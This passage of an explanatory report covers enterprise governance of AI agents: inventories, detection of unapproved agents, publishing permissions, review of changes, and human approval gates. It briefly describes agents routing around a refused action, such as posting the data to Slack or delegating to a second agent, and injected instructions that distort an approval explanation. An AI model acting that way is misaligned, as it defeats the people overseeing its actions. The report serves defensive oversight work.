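Even so, Microsoft's IT department still checks the inventory for accuracy and takes discrepancies to the product teams, and lifecycle support and risk signals are still evolving, Redmond Channel Partner reports. In their April presentation, Powers and colleagues rated the department's ability to detect risky agents as having "partial blind spots". Microsoft builds most of the platforms involved and has a large staff to oversee them, so a smaller company with agents from five vendors should expect a less complete view of its agents.

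### OpenAI's admin console and Compliance API

OpenAI gives companies two ways to see their workspace agents. The admin console shows which agents exist and how people use them, including each agent's number of runs and unique users. According to OpenAI, the Compliance API, which a company's own software can connect to, provides the full configuration of every agent, a log of every change and a trace of every run.

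The console shows that the invoice agent exists and that the accounts department relies on it. To record the connectors, triggers and connected accounts for hundreds of agents, the company has to use the API and write or buy software to collect the data. OpenAI offers its compliance platform to Enterprise and Edu customers, so a small firm on the Business plan may have to open agents one by one, which is feasible for twenty agents but tedious for two hundred.

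OpenAI's tools give more detail than Agent 365 but cover fewer agents, only those that run in ChatGPT. OpenAI's description of the tools dates from April, before the company added message-triggered tasks and the @ChatGPT assistant. A security team should confirm that these newer kinds of agent appear in the data before treating the list as complete.

### Detecting agents on employees' computers

The analyst's script appears in neither company's registry. A software inventory won't find it either, because a script of a few dozen lines has no installer, and Windows lists it only as an ordinary program called python.exe. To find agents like it, Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans a Windows computer every hour.

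An organisation cannot reliably tell agents from other programs by behaviour alone. An agent typically keeps a connection open to a language model and runs commands in a shell, the part of an operating system that carries out typed instructions. Many harmless programs also hold a connection open and run commands. For any agent, one can write a "behavioural twin", Canale and Soulis's term for the same script connected to some other service instead of a language model. A rule based only on behaviour has to treat the two alike, so it either misses the agent or flags the twin.

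Agent Detector therefore also compares the program's connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services, and looks at installed tools, settings and traces of past use. It reports a probable agent when a program both contacts a language model and runs a shell.

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. The agents were scripts that contacted real AI services with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell or, in one case, controlled a browser. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, and most of the others were routine programming jobs such as installing packages. Each test lasted about half a minute, during which Agent Detector scanned three times. They ran all the tests five times and counted a program as flagged if a detector caught it in most of the runs.

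| Detection method | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, known script-running programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as expected, but they also flagged a routine package installation. On the same laptop, the broader rule also flagged a code editor and Windows' own desktop program. A company that warned every employee whose computer matched such a rule would soon annoy its programmers with false alarms.

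Canale and Soulis acknowledge that Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. They corrected two of the program's rules after it failed on these same tests. It detected two of the twelve agents in only three runs out of five. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found is 74% to 100%. The laptop ran a home edition of Windows, outside any company's management system, and the harmless workloads were a small sample of what people run at work. The experiment is good evidence that behaviour alone isn't enough to detect agents, but it doesn't show what detection rate a company could expect across its own computers.

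Scans can also miss a running agent because of their timing. The main tests scanned each agent within seconds of its start, whereas a company would scan once an hour. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran an agent that called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. They scanned at 40 random moments and detected the agent 15 times.

How much this matters depends on how long the agent works. If each hourly scan has a 15-in-40 chance of seeing an agent that runs all day, and the scans are independent, the chance that eight scans all miss it is

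$$\left(1 - \tfrac{15}{40}\right)^8 \approx 0.02$$

So the company would almost certainly find it within a day. But if an agent works for only five minutes a day, the daily chance of finding it is roughly 3%, because a scan falls within those five minutes about one day in twelve and then detects the agent about one time in three.

These odds hold only for providers that have their own internet addresses, as Anthropic does. Many others share addresses with unrelated websites, and Agent Detector can recognise them only while Windows still stores the name that the program looked up. In the experiment, Windows never stored the name for as long as five minutes. The tool also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar intermediary.

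Microsoft has begun to offer similar detection in its own security products, starting with detection of a personal agent called OpenClaw. Canale and Soulis point out that it searches for a list of named products, so it would miss the analyst's script. It also doesn't notify employees, while Agent Detector tells them that the tool isn't approved and asks them to acknowledge the notice. Neither would find the invoice agent, which never runs on the clerk's computer. For a company worried mainly about agent-builder platforms, scanning computers supplements the platforms' own lists.

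### Turning an inventory into findings

In February 2026, Microsoft published ten misconfigurations that its security staff commonly see in agents, along with ready-made searches that find them in Copilot Studio. The searches run in Microsoft Defender, the company's security software. The table shows which part of the inventory would reveal each misconfiguration and how each applies to the invoice agent.

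| Misconfiguration | Where it shows | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the whole organisation or broad groups | Audience | No |
| Usable without signing in | Audience | No |
| Makes risky direct web requests, such as unencrypted ones | Connectors | No |
| Can send data out by email | Write actions | Yes |
| Dormant agent, connection or action | Last use | No |
| Runs on the builder's credentials | Connected accounts | Yes |
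| Contains passwords or keys in its text | Full configuration | No |
| Has MCP tools | Connectors | No |
| Lets the model choose actions but has no instructions | Full configuration | No |
| Orphaned | Present owner | No |

Eight of the ten show up in the fields of an ordinary inventory entry. Finding the other two requires the agent's full configuration, because an inventory entry would not record that an agent contains a password.

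A match is a reason to look at the agent, but it doesn't always mean something is wrong. The search for MCP tools finds every agent that has one, even if the tool is well maintained. One of the email searches finds agents that send email to outside addresses, but the invoice agent is supposed to email an outside auditor. Microsoft doesn't say how common each of the ten problems is, so a company can't tell from the list which ones it is most likely to have.

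In an example from Microsoft, someone on a support team builds a help-desk agent with simple instructions and connects it to a company database through an MCP tool so that it can look up customer information. The builder then decides that the agent doesn't need a sign-in because it is only for internal use. Microsoft says this agent has more than half of the ten problems.

The description alone shows several of them: the agent has an MCP tool, it requires no sign-in, and its builder has apparently shared it widely. It probably also runs on the builder's credentials, since without a sign-in it can't use the account of the person asking. Each choice seemed reasonable to the builder, but together they may let anyone with the link query a customer database. Microsoft says security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates an agent like this one. In the example, the search for agents without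 a sign-in found it.

### Dormant agents

A dormant agent is one that nobody has used for some time. Microsoft's searches look for published agents not used in 30 days, unpublished agents not modified in 30 days, actions an agent never uses, and unused connections that still carry the builder's credentials.

People can still call a published agent after it falls out of use, and its connections may still work. If the clerk abandoned the invoice agent, a colleague could start it months later by mentioning it in Slack, and it would search the clerk's files as before. Microsoft adds that attackers often look for such forgotten configurations because security teams concentrate on the agents in active use.

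The 30-day limit will catch some agents that people still need, such as one that prepares a quarterly tax return and is idle for most of the year. If the inventory lists an agent's owner, asking them is an easy way to find out whether it is still needed.

A more serious gap is that a scheduled agent can look active when nobody uses it. The invoice agent runs every weekday at 8 a.m., so it would never count as dormant, even if everyone in accounts had stopped reading its reports. Recording when a person last used or edited the agent, as well as when it last ran, might help. The number of unique users in OpenAI's console gives a rough idea of whether people still use an agent.

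### Orphaned agents

An agent becomes orphaned when its owner leaves the organisation or has their account disabled. It may carry on working, with nobody responsible for correcting its instructions, reviewing its access or answering questions about it. Microsoft's search for orphaned agents looks for owners with disabled accounts.

When the clerk leaves, the invoice agent may fail or keep running, depending on its connected accounts. If it uses the clerk's own login, closing the clerk's Google account should cut off Gmail and Drive. The agent would then fail, and the accounts department would notice. If it uses a service account, as OpenAI recommends, it keeps running. Service accounts are safer, but they make orphaned agents easier to miss, so a company that moves its agents to them needs an accurate owner field more.

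The search also misses owners who change jobs within the company. If the clerk moves to payroll, the account remains active and the inventory still lists the clerk as the owner, but the clerk may have stopped thinking about invoices. Regularly asking owners to confirm their ownership would catch this. Microsoft calls this confirmation "attestation" and requires it for agents that belong to teams.

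Powers and colleagues describe how Microsoft's IT department handles ownership. In general, every agent must have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, and the department deletes agents that break the rules or become orphaned. The details vary with the risk:

- For simple agents made in Agent Builder, with no files or actions, the department doesn't enforce ownership, because little could go wrong if someone else took one over. It deletes the orphans.
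- If such an agent has files embedded in it, the builder must name a second owner when sharing it.
- An agent in an employee's personal Copilot Studio environment disappears with the whole environment when the employee leaves.
- An agent in a shared Copilot Studio environment stays as long as the environment's owners keep confirming that it complies with the rules.

The department was still planning some of the automation for this in April. The approach seems sensible because it avoids tracking owners for agents that hardly need one. A second owner is especially useful for an agent like the invoice agent, which one person built but a department depends on. Deleting it when the clerk left would remove the security risk but also disrupt the department's work. A second owner in accounts could take it over, replace the clerk's login and keep it running.

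### The objection that a list controls nothing

A sceptic could point out that the entry for the invoice agent doesn't prevent a single email. This is true, and Canale and Soulis make a similar point with a simple model of unapproved tools. Let $S_t$ be the number of tools in month $t$, $n$ the number that employees add each month, and $\delta$ the share that the company retires each month. Then

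$$S_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)S_t + n$$

and the number of tools settles at $n/\delta$. If employees add 40 agents a month and the company retires 5% of them, it ends up with 800. If it retires 10%, it ends up with 400. Discovery doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. It makes a difference only when somebody retires the agents that it turns up, but nobody can deliberately retire an agent without finding it first.

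In this model, a tool also counts as retired when people abandon it. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet but not for an agent, because an abandoned agent may keep its access. A company should count an agent as retired only once someone has disconnected it. Canale and Soulis also consider agents that create other agents, which could make the total grow exponentially, but they know of no measurement of how often this happens.

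An incomplete list could also make managers feel safer than they are. The available figures suggest that most lists are incomplete, though nearly all these figures come from companies that sell a remedy. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) takes its headline figure from a study by Reco, a security vendor. Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's finding that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's AI. That vendor studied customers of its own discovery product, who may have bought it because they knew they had a problem. *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI* (Riley, 2026) covers a similar finding from a third security company.

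In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people around the world, which Canale and Soulis also cite, 61% said they had avoided revealing their use of AI at work. That makes widespread under-reporting believable. But the survey asked about AI use in general, and Reco counted AI tools, so neither figure measures how many agents on builder platforms are missing from company inventories.

The practical answer to both objections is to judge an inventory by what people do with it. For the invoice agent, that would mean replacing the clerk's login, restricting email to the auditor's address, naming a second owner and reviewing the agent again. Someone needs the time and authority to insist on these changes. Garima Tiwari, who manages Microsoft's internal use of Agent 365, told Redmond Channel Partner that the hardest part was getting the IT, security, identity, product and business teams to look at the same information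 every week and act on it together. She had expected it to be the technology.

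## Who may create, connect and publish agents

The accounts department already depends on the invoice agent by the time it appears in an inventory. A company can prevent many problems earlier by controlling how an agent moves from a private draft to company-wide use. It has to decide who may build agents, which connectors they may use, who may share an agent, who reviews it before it is shared, and which later changes need another review. The platforms differ most in how they handle later changes, and several require no new review.

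### Who may build agents

OpenAI divides access to workspace agents into four permissions:

- Using agents means browsing and running them.
- Building means creating, editing and duplicating them.
- Publishing means listing them in the company's directory.
- Publishing with agent-owned connections covers agents that run on a shared connection.

The clerk can make a private draft with only the building permission, but also needs the last permission to publish an agent that colleagues can run without signing in.

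These permissions apply to people, not to individual agents. If an administrator lets the clerk publish the invoice agent, the clerk can publish any other agent too. A company can use the permissions to limit publishing to people it considers competent, but not to show that somebody has checked a particular agent.

Enterprise and Edu customers assign permissions through custom roles, and an employee can have several roles. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, the permissions of those roles add up, so "off" in one role doesn't cancel "on" in another. For example, a clerk in an accounts department whose role has publishing off can still publish if they also belong to a project group whose role has it on. To be sure that someone lacks a permission, an administrator has to check every role that person holds, including those they get through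 groups.

OpenAI says the four agent permissions are available on the Business plan, but it doesn't list Business among the plans that have custom roles. A small firm should check whether Business lets it grant the permissions to individuals or only to everyone at once.

Copilot Studio's controls depend more on where people build. Microsoft (2025) describes a "green zone" where builders experiment in personal development environments. An administrator can send builders there automatically and set rules on connectors, sharing and sign-in. When an agent is ready for other people, a pipeline certifies it and moves it to a production environment. The clerk could start building without asking anyone, but the draft would stay under strict rules until it passed that step.

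### Which connectors and actions are available

On ChatGPT's Business plan, apps are on by default, so the clerk could connect Gmail, Drive and Slack without an administrator having considered them. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces start with a selected set of apps on, and OpenAI generally leaves new apps off until an administrator enables them. Actions on Google Docs, Sheets and Slides are on by default for Business and off for Enterprise and Edu. Workspace agents were off at launch for Enterprise, but OpenAI doesn't state a default for Business.

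Defaults can change within months. In July 2026, all apps were off by default on Enterprise and Edu plans, according to OpenAI's *Kawalan pentadbir, keselamatan dan pematuhan untuk pemalam dan aplikasi*, a Malay version of its help page. Administrators should check the actual settings rather than rely on a description of the defaults.

A connector can also gain new actions after a company has approved it. In ChatGPT, an administrator chooses in advance whether to enable all new actions, those that only read data, or none. This choice doesn't affect existing actions, and some apps don't offer it.

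Suppose the Gmail connector gains an action that sets up automatic forwarding. If the company enables all new actions, the set $A$ in the reach formula grows without anyone editing the invoice agent. Only the builder's restrictions and the scope can then keep the agent from using the new action. Enabling only new read actions prevents this, but a new read action might still open data that nobody had considered. For email and file storage, disabling new actions is safest, provided someone regularly checks whether any are worth enabling.

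Administrators can also restrict the accounts and content behind a connector. For some apps, they can list the email domains whose accounts may connect, which would stop the clerk from attaching a private Gmail account. If they leave the list empty, accounts from any domain can connect. Where the feature is available on Enterprise, they can block whole shared drives in Google Drive, but not single folders or files. This is a good way to keep a payroll drive away from ChatGPT, but restricting the invoice agent to its purchase order folder still requires a service account with narrow access.

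In Copilot Studio, every connector is available to every builder by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*. To change this, an administrator writes a data policy that sorts connectors into Business, Non-business and Blocked groups. An agent can't use Blocked connectors or combine Business connectors with Non-business ones.

The rule against combining groups is unusual because it restricts the movement of data between connectors. If the clerk had built the invoice agent in Copilot Studio, and the policy put Drive under Business and Gmail under Non-business, the agent couldn't copy a contract from Drive into an email. It also couldn't do its only job, comparing invoices in Gmail with purchase orders in Drive. The policy covers every agent in the environment, so an administrator who wants to allow this combination has to allow it for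 all of them or give the invoice agent its own environment.

Administrators can use the same policies to block direct web requests, particular publishing channels, triggers that start an agent without a person, and agents that don't require a sign-in. Microsoft enforces the policies for all customers and no longer supports exemptions. When an agent breaks a policy, the Publish button stops working. Existing agents that break a new policy fail when someone publishes or runs them, so an administrator should check which agents a policy affects before turning it on.

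Microsoft also developed a stricter version that allows only the connectors, actions and MCP servers on an approved list. It became generally available on 4 June 2026, but Microsoft has since disabled it and says it will announce a new date, according to a notice on itelio.

Gemini Enterprise already works more like an approved list. An administrator has to add Gmail before the clerk can use it, whereas in Copilot Studio the clerk can use it unless an administrator blocks it. The difference matters most in companies where nobody has changed the default settings.

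### Who may share an agent

In ChatGPT, an agent's owner decides whether to open it to the whole company. OpenAI describes the publishing permission as applying to the directory, but an owner can also create a link that works for anyone in the company. An administrator who withholds the permission should test whether doing so also blocks the link.

Copilot Studio has finer limits on sharing, which Microsoft offers as a preview in environments with extra management features. An administrator can stop builders from adding editors, sharing with groups, or sharing with more than a set number of users, such as 20. The limits apply only to new sharing. If the clerk has shared an agent with 300 people and the administrator then sets a limit of 20, all 300 keep their access, and the clerk can remove people but not add any until the agent complies. A company should set these limits before its staff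 start building.

Before an agent goes live, Copilot Studio also warns the builder if the agent needs no sign-in, runs on the builder's credentials or is open to everyone in the organisation, but the builder can publish anyway. All three settings are among the ten common misconfigurations that Microsoft published in February, so some builders evidently publish despite the warnings.

On Gemini Enterprise, owners can by default share an agent with any colleague without approval, but not with groups. They can still share each agent with up to 1,500 individual accounts, according to Google Cloud's *Share a workflow*, and most companies employ fewer people than that. Google Cloud's *Share an agent* warns that people who receive a chat agent can ask about its files and data sources even if they can't open them directly.

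### Who reviews an agent before release

OpenAI describes no built-in review of workspace agents. It advises administrators to define their own procedures for review, approval and rollback before they widely release agents that can write to other systems. OpenAI says administrators can unpublish or delete agents, and builders can restore earlier versions. A company using these agents has to run the review itself, perhaps with a form or a ticket, and a builder with the right permission can skip it.

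Microsoft has a queue in which administrators approve or reject agents for company-wide release. Copilot Studio agents go through it before they appear in the organisation's section of the app store. Since May 2026, employees have also been able to submit agents from Agent Builder, Microsoft's simpler tool. For these submissions, the reviewer sees the agent's name, description, capabilities, knowledge sources, sensitivity label and developer details.

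Topedia's *From Agent Builder to the Agent Store* (2026) points out that administrators get no notification when someone submits one of these agents. They have to check the queue or set up a separate way for builders to alert them. Otherwise, a request could wait for weeks without the builder knowing why.

An Agent Builder user can also avoid the review queue by sharing an agent directly. According to Microsoft, nobody reviews agents shared this way, and changes to them take effect immediately. itelio's *Org-Wide Sharing Control for Agents Built in Copilot Studio lite* explains that, by default, any user can create a link for the entire organisation. Administrators can restrict such links to chosen people or turn them off.

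### Why an approval goes out of date

The clerk added Slack and email to the invoice agent in June. Every setting allowed this, but the review from May no longer matched the agent. The table shows how the main platforms handle this problem.

| Platform | Review before company-wide release | Review when someone edits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT workspace agents | None built in | None built in |
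| Copilot Studio | Required for the organisation's section of the store | Only for changes to its listing and a few other details |
| Agent Builder, store version | Required | Required for every update |
| Gemini Enterprise workflows | Off by default | None |
| Glean | Optional | Optional, for every new version |

In Copilot Studio, the builder of an approved agent needs new approval to change its icon or description, or to let users add it to a team. But Microsoft says builders can publish "content updates" as often as they like, and everyone who uses the agent receives them. Microsoft doesn't name tools or connectors among the details that need approval. A builder might therefore be able to rewrite the agent's instructions without new approval.

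Agent Builder has a better rule for updates than Gemini Enterprise, even though its agents are usually simpler. People who install an agent from Agent Builder's store keep the last approved version until an administrator, who sees what has changed, approves a new one. On Gemini Enterprise, an administrator can require approval the first time someone shares a workflow, but later versions reach all its users without review.

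Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, lets companies enforce review more generally. Its *Review and publish changes to shared agents* describes a setting that requires approval of every new version, either for all shared agents or only for those open to the whole company. The builder explains the change, and a moderator receives an email and, for some types of agent, a summary of the differences. The old version stays live during the review. However, employees with the "Agent Creator" role are exempt, so a company that gives this role to every keen builder would review only the changes made by occasional builders.

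A sensible rule is to require a review only when an edit expands what an agent can reach, creates a new route for data or lets more people use the agent. The next table applies this rule to ChatGPT.

| Change | New review? | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a typing error or adding a sample question | No | Any editor |
| Giving the agent a new task in its instructions | Yes, if the task involves a write action | Any editor |
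| Adding a connector or write action | Yes | Any editor, but only the owner while the agent is in Slack |
| Adding a custom MCP server | Yes | Owner |
| Opening the agent to the company or to a Slack channel | Yes | Owner |

OpenAI reserves some of the riskiest changes for an agent's owner, so a well-meaning colleague can't make them. This wouldn't have stopped the clerk's June changes to the invoice agent, because the clerk owns it.

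A rough calculation shows why a single approval isn't enough. Suppose editors publish four new versions of an agent each month, and each version has a 5% chance of expanding its reach or audience, independently of the others. These figures are invented. After six months, the chance that none of the 24 versions has done so is

$$0.95^{24} \approx 0.29$$

The original approval would probably be out of date, even though very few edits mattered. A company with 100 such agents would have 400 reviews a month if it reviewed every version, but about 20 if it reviewed only the versions that expanded something. At half an hour per review, that is 200 hours a month compared with about 10.

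To review only those 20, the company needs a way to pick them out. An Enterprise customer of OpenAI could write software that regularly collects each agent's configuration through the Compliance API and compares it with the approved one. This would find a new connector soon after it went live but, unlike Glean, it wouldn't hold the new version back.

Some important changes don't involve a new version. A manager might add people to a group that can use the agent, or the clerk might gain access to more folders. So an approval should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months.

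A change of owner is another good time for a review, because the new owner may know little about the agent's connections. On Gemini Enterprise, when an administrator transfers an agent, Google Cloud disables its schedules and event triggers until the new owner turns them back on. The new owner therefore has to decide whether the agent should run, though this isn't a review. Administrators can transfer only shared agents, so they can't hand a useful private agent to someone else when its builder leaves.

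### Does strict review drive employees to unapproved tools?

A common objection to strict review is that employees will bypass it. A clerk who has to wait three weeks for permission might put a Zapier subscription on a company credit card instead. An agent built there would have the same access to invoices, and the security team wouldn't know about it.

This is plausible, but there seems to be no published comparison of how many unapproved agents employees make under strict and lenient rules. Surveys in which employees admit to hiding their AI use don't show that slow reviews caused it, since some employees may not have known there was an approved tool.

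The objection is much stronger against rules that stop people from building anything without permission than against a review that starts only when a builder wants to share an agent. With something like Microsoft's green zone, the clerk could have a working private agent on the first day, and would have less reason to look elsewhere. A quick answer matters too, so the missing notifications in Microsoft's queue are a security problem as well as a nuisance.

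A company can also make the alternatives harder to use. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to stop accounts on the company's email domain from connecting to outside ChatGPT workspaces, so an employee couldn't attach a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account. The block covers 29 apps, including Gmail, Google Drive and Slack, but it leaves existing connections in place and doesn't affect other companies' AI products. Employees could still download invoices and upload them by hand.

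On balance, companies should let employees build private agents with few checks and save reviewers' time for agents that other people will use or that can write to company systems. Very sensitive systems, such as payroll, may be an exception, because even a private agent could do enough damage there to justify a review before anyone connects it.

### A graded policy for the invoice agent

Microsoft recommends a graded approach in its guidance on managing agents. Personal agents stay in their builders' own environments with sharing off, shared agents need an IT administrator's approval, and some development is only for professionals. A similar policy for the invoice agent might look like this:

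| | Private draft | Accounts department | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | Nobody | A trained reviewer in IT, within two working days | The security team and the finance director |
| Connected account | The clerk's own login | A service account for the invoice mailbox and purchase order folder | A service account for one list of payment dates |
| Permitted actions | Reading Gmail and Drive | Reading both, posting to one Slack channel, emailing the auditor | Reading the list |
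| Audience | The clerk | Accounts staff, in a channel without outsiders | All employees |
| New review | Before anyone else can use it, or before it can write | When its reach or audience grows, and every six months | For every new version, and every six months |

The company-wide version should be a separate agent. Other employees may want to know when the company will pay a supplier, but they do not need to search invoices or email the auditor.

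ChatGPT can enforce only part of this policy. The company could give most employees permission to build agents and reserve both publishing permissions for a few reviewers. Because only an agent's owner can list it in the directory, either a reviewer would have to own the published agent or an administrator would have to give the clerk publishing permission after the review. With that permission, the clerk could also publish agents that nobody had reviewed.

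The read-only limit on drafts is harder to enforce because OpenAI's settings for connector actions don't distinguish drafts from published agents. An administrator who lets the department's agent send email can't use those settings to stop the clerk's next draft from sending email too.

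## How an action is held until a person approves it

If the clerk's next draft agent can send email as soon as it exists, the last chance to stop a bad message is an approval gate, which holds the message until a person decides whether to send it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found some form of approval during a run in 15 of them. Many of the 21 are coding tools, whose users are programmers watching the agent work, while staff in an accounts department have less expertise and may not be watching.

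### From proposed action to logged outcome

Suppose the invoice agent has prepared the month-end list of payments for the auditor. A complete approval gate has seven steps.

| Step | In the invoice agent | If the step is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a call | The model asks the platform to send an email with a stated recipient, text and attachment | The agent acts directly, so the platform has nothing to intercept |
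| Policy classifies the call | The platform finds that sending email needs approval | Every action waits, or none does |
| The run pauses | The platform doesn't pass the email to Gmail yet | The clerk learns of an email that has already gone |
| A person sees the request | The clerk reads the recipient, text and attachment | The clerk approves blindly |
| The decision covers those exact details | The clerk's approval is good for this email to this address | The agent could change the recipient after the approval |
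| The action runs or the platform refuses it | Gmail sends the email, or the agent learns that the clerk said no | The agent stays stuck, or treats silence as permission |
| The platform logs the outcome | The log names the clerk, the decision and the result | Nobody can show later who approved the email |

The software that carries out the calls has to perform the second step, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "ask before sending email."

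OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its toolkit for programmers who write their own agents, says that the toolkit checks whether a call needs approval just before running it. If the call does and nobody has decided yet, the toolkit records it as pending instead of running it. At the end of that turn, the run pauses and returns all its pending calls. The surrounding program marks calls as approved or rejected, then resumes the run from where it stopped. It can decide some calls and leave others pending.

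The list includes calls from any agents the first agent has brought in to help. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the approval step by handing the email to a second agent.

The toolkit also lets a program approve a tool for the rest of the run, which can weaken the fifth step. If the clerk approved the auditor's email this way, a second email in the same run could go to a stranger without another approval request. Even approval for one exact call may not prevent changes to what the clerk saw. If the email links to a spreadsheet in Drive, a colleague could change the spreadsheet after the clerk approves the email. Attaching a copy of the spreadsheet instead of linking to it avoids this.

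When a person refuses an action, the toolkit sends the model a message, and the program can include a reason. A reason such as "The auditor's address has changed" might help the agent correct itself. But the model may also try to finish the job another way, such as by posting the list to Slack. Requiring approval for email therefore does little good if the agent can send the same data another way without approval.

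### Which actions should wait

Whether an action needs approval usually depends on whether it writes or only reads, whether anyone can undo it, whether someone outside the company receives anything, how sensitive the data is, and how much money is involved. The examples in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* fit similar criteria and include sending messages, deleting files, changing sharing settings, making purchases and sharing personal or financial information.

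Singapore has published unusually detailed advice on where to put approval points. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched a framework for AI agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework offers guidance to organisations. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed it, revised it in May after more than 60 companies sent feedback. The revised version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

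- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database that has nothing to do with the agent's job.
- Actions that a particular user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The list includes sending communications, so a strict reading would cover both of the invoice agent's write actions. Unusual behaviour is the hardest of the four to build into an approval gate. A rule attached to the Drive connector can detect that the agent is opening a file, but not that it has never opened a payroll file before. IMDA recommends automated monitoring alongside human approval, partly to catch cases like this.

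In one of the framework's case studies, Dayos, which sells automation software, applied such criteria when it replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent. It first scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

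Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, which is questionable. The company can reset the password again, but if the first reset let an intruder into an account, the second won't recover what the intruder copied. The person who confirms the reset is also the person who asked for it, so the confirmation doesn't protect against an impostor. A company judging whether an action is reversible should consider whether it can undo the consequences as well as the action.

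A rough cost comparison helps with less obvious cases. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it goes ahead, $d$ the chance that the approver catches the error, and $c$ the cost of one review. Asking is worthwhile when

$$p \times L \times d > c$$

Suppose 2% of the invoice agent's Slack posts are wrong, each mistake costs \$10 to sort out, and the approver would catch 80% of them. Each review then saves 16 cents on average, but the half minute it takes the clerk might cost 50 cents. If 1% of emails to the auditor are wrong and each mistake costs \$5,000, a review with the same catch rate saves \$40 on average and might cost a dollar or two. These figures are invented, but a company could replace them with its own estimates.

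The comparison works for ordinary mistakes but is less reliable for prompt injection, because an attacker chooses the action and will pick one that does a lot of damage. For an action that an attacker would want, a company should consider the worst plausible loss, even if the agent almost never gets that action wrong on its own.

The next table applies the criteria to six actions. For the last action, we assume that the company has connected its accounting software to the invoice agent.

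| Action | Type | Can anyone undo it? | Outside recipient | Data | Money | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a new invoice | Read | Nothing to undo | None | One supplier's prices and bank details | None | Go ahead |
| Searching Drive for a purchase order | Read | Nothing to undo | None | 14,000 files on the clerk's login | None | Go ahead, after a service account limits the search to one folder |
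| Posting a mismatch to Slack | Write | Partly, since people may have read it | The contractor in the channel | One invoice | None | Ask until the contractor leaves the channel, then go ahead |
| Emailing the monthly list to the auditor | Write | No | The auditor | A month of payments | None directly | Ask the clerk |
| Emailing any other address | Write | No | Unknown | Anything the agent can read | None directly | Refuse |
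| Changing a supplier's bank details | Write | Only before the next payment | None | Bank details | Every later payment to that supplier | Ask a second person |

The two emails use the same Gmail action but need different treatment. A setting that applies to sending email in general can't distinguish them, so the company also needs a fixed rule on recipients (an action constraint).

An approval threshold for payments has a similar weakness. If only payments over \$1,000 need approval, an agent can make ten payments of \$900 without any approval. A limit on the total paid per day or per supplier would catch this.

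### What the approver sees and can choose

In most of the products that Wang and colleagues reviewed, an approval request covers a single command or call. Some products ask for approval of a whole plan before the agent starts, or show the exact changes to a file. Plans and file changes give the approver more information than single-command requests, which often contain only the raw command or even less. An accounts clerk, for example, would struggle to judge a call to Gmail from its raw text.

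IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For example, when CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes a complex command to back up a database, it explains in plain language where the backup will go and that the original will not change. This is helpful, but if the same model writes both the command and the explanation, an injected instruction could distort both. For the invoice agent, the platform should take the recipient's address and the attachment directly from the proposed call, and show the agent's explanation separately.

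For a simple action, the approver only needs to be able to allow or refuse it. IMDA suggests letting people edit an agent's plan before it proceeds, and requiring a written reason for decisions on high-risk actions. Editing would suit the auditor's email, because the clerk could correct one figure instead of rejecting the message and starting again.

Many products also let users save an approval. This reduces interruptions, but Wang and colleagues point out that each saved approval adds to what the agent may do without asking, and that products seldom let users remove these approvals later. CodeBuddy limits this by making approval to edit files expire at the end of the session. It can also ask again if a later version of an approved command looks suspicious.

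Another option is to ask for approval only when an action seems risky. In tests of a research prototype that Wang and colleagues describe, this blocked all targeted attacks but reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. They found no product that had adopted the method by April 2026. ChatGPT now has a similar setting, "Allow low-risk actions". Under this setting, ChatGPT may still ask for confirmation of riskier actions or refuse them.

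### Who turns the gate on

In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, administrators decide when ChatGPT must ask for approval. They can require approval for everything, including reading, or let ChatGPT read without asking, or let it take low-risk actions without asking. The standard company-wide menu doesn't include "Allow all actions", though administrators may be able to choose it for an individual app. OpenAI says employees can't choose to "always allow" an action when ChatGPT asks them about it.

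These settings don't cover workspace agents. OpenAI says each agent's builder decides when the agent asks its users for approval. Write actions start on "Always ask", but the builder can change this to "Never ask" for some apps, or choose a custom setting for particular actions. Even if an administrator required approval for every action in ChatGPT conversations, the clerk could still let the invoice agent send email without asking anyone.

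The strictest central control therefore applies to conversations, where somebody is already present, while the builder decides whether agents that may run alone need approval. A builder who selects "Never ask" makes that choice for everyone who uses the agent, whereas an employee who approves an action in a conversation decides only for that conversation.

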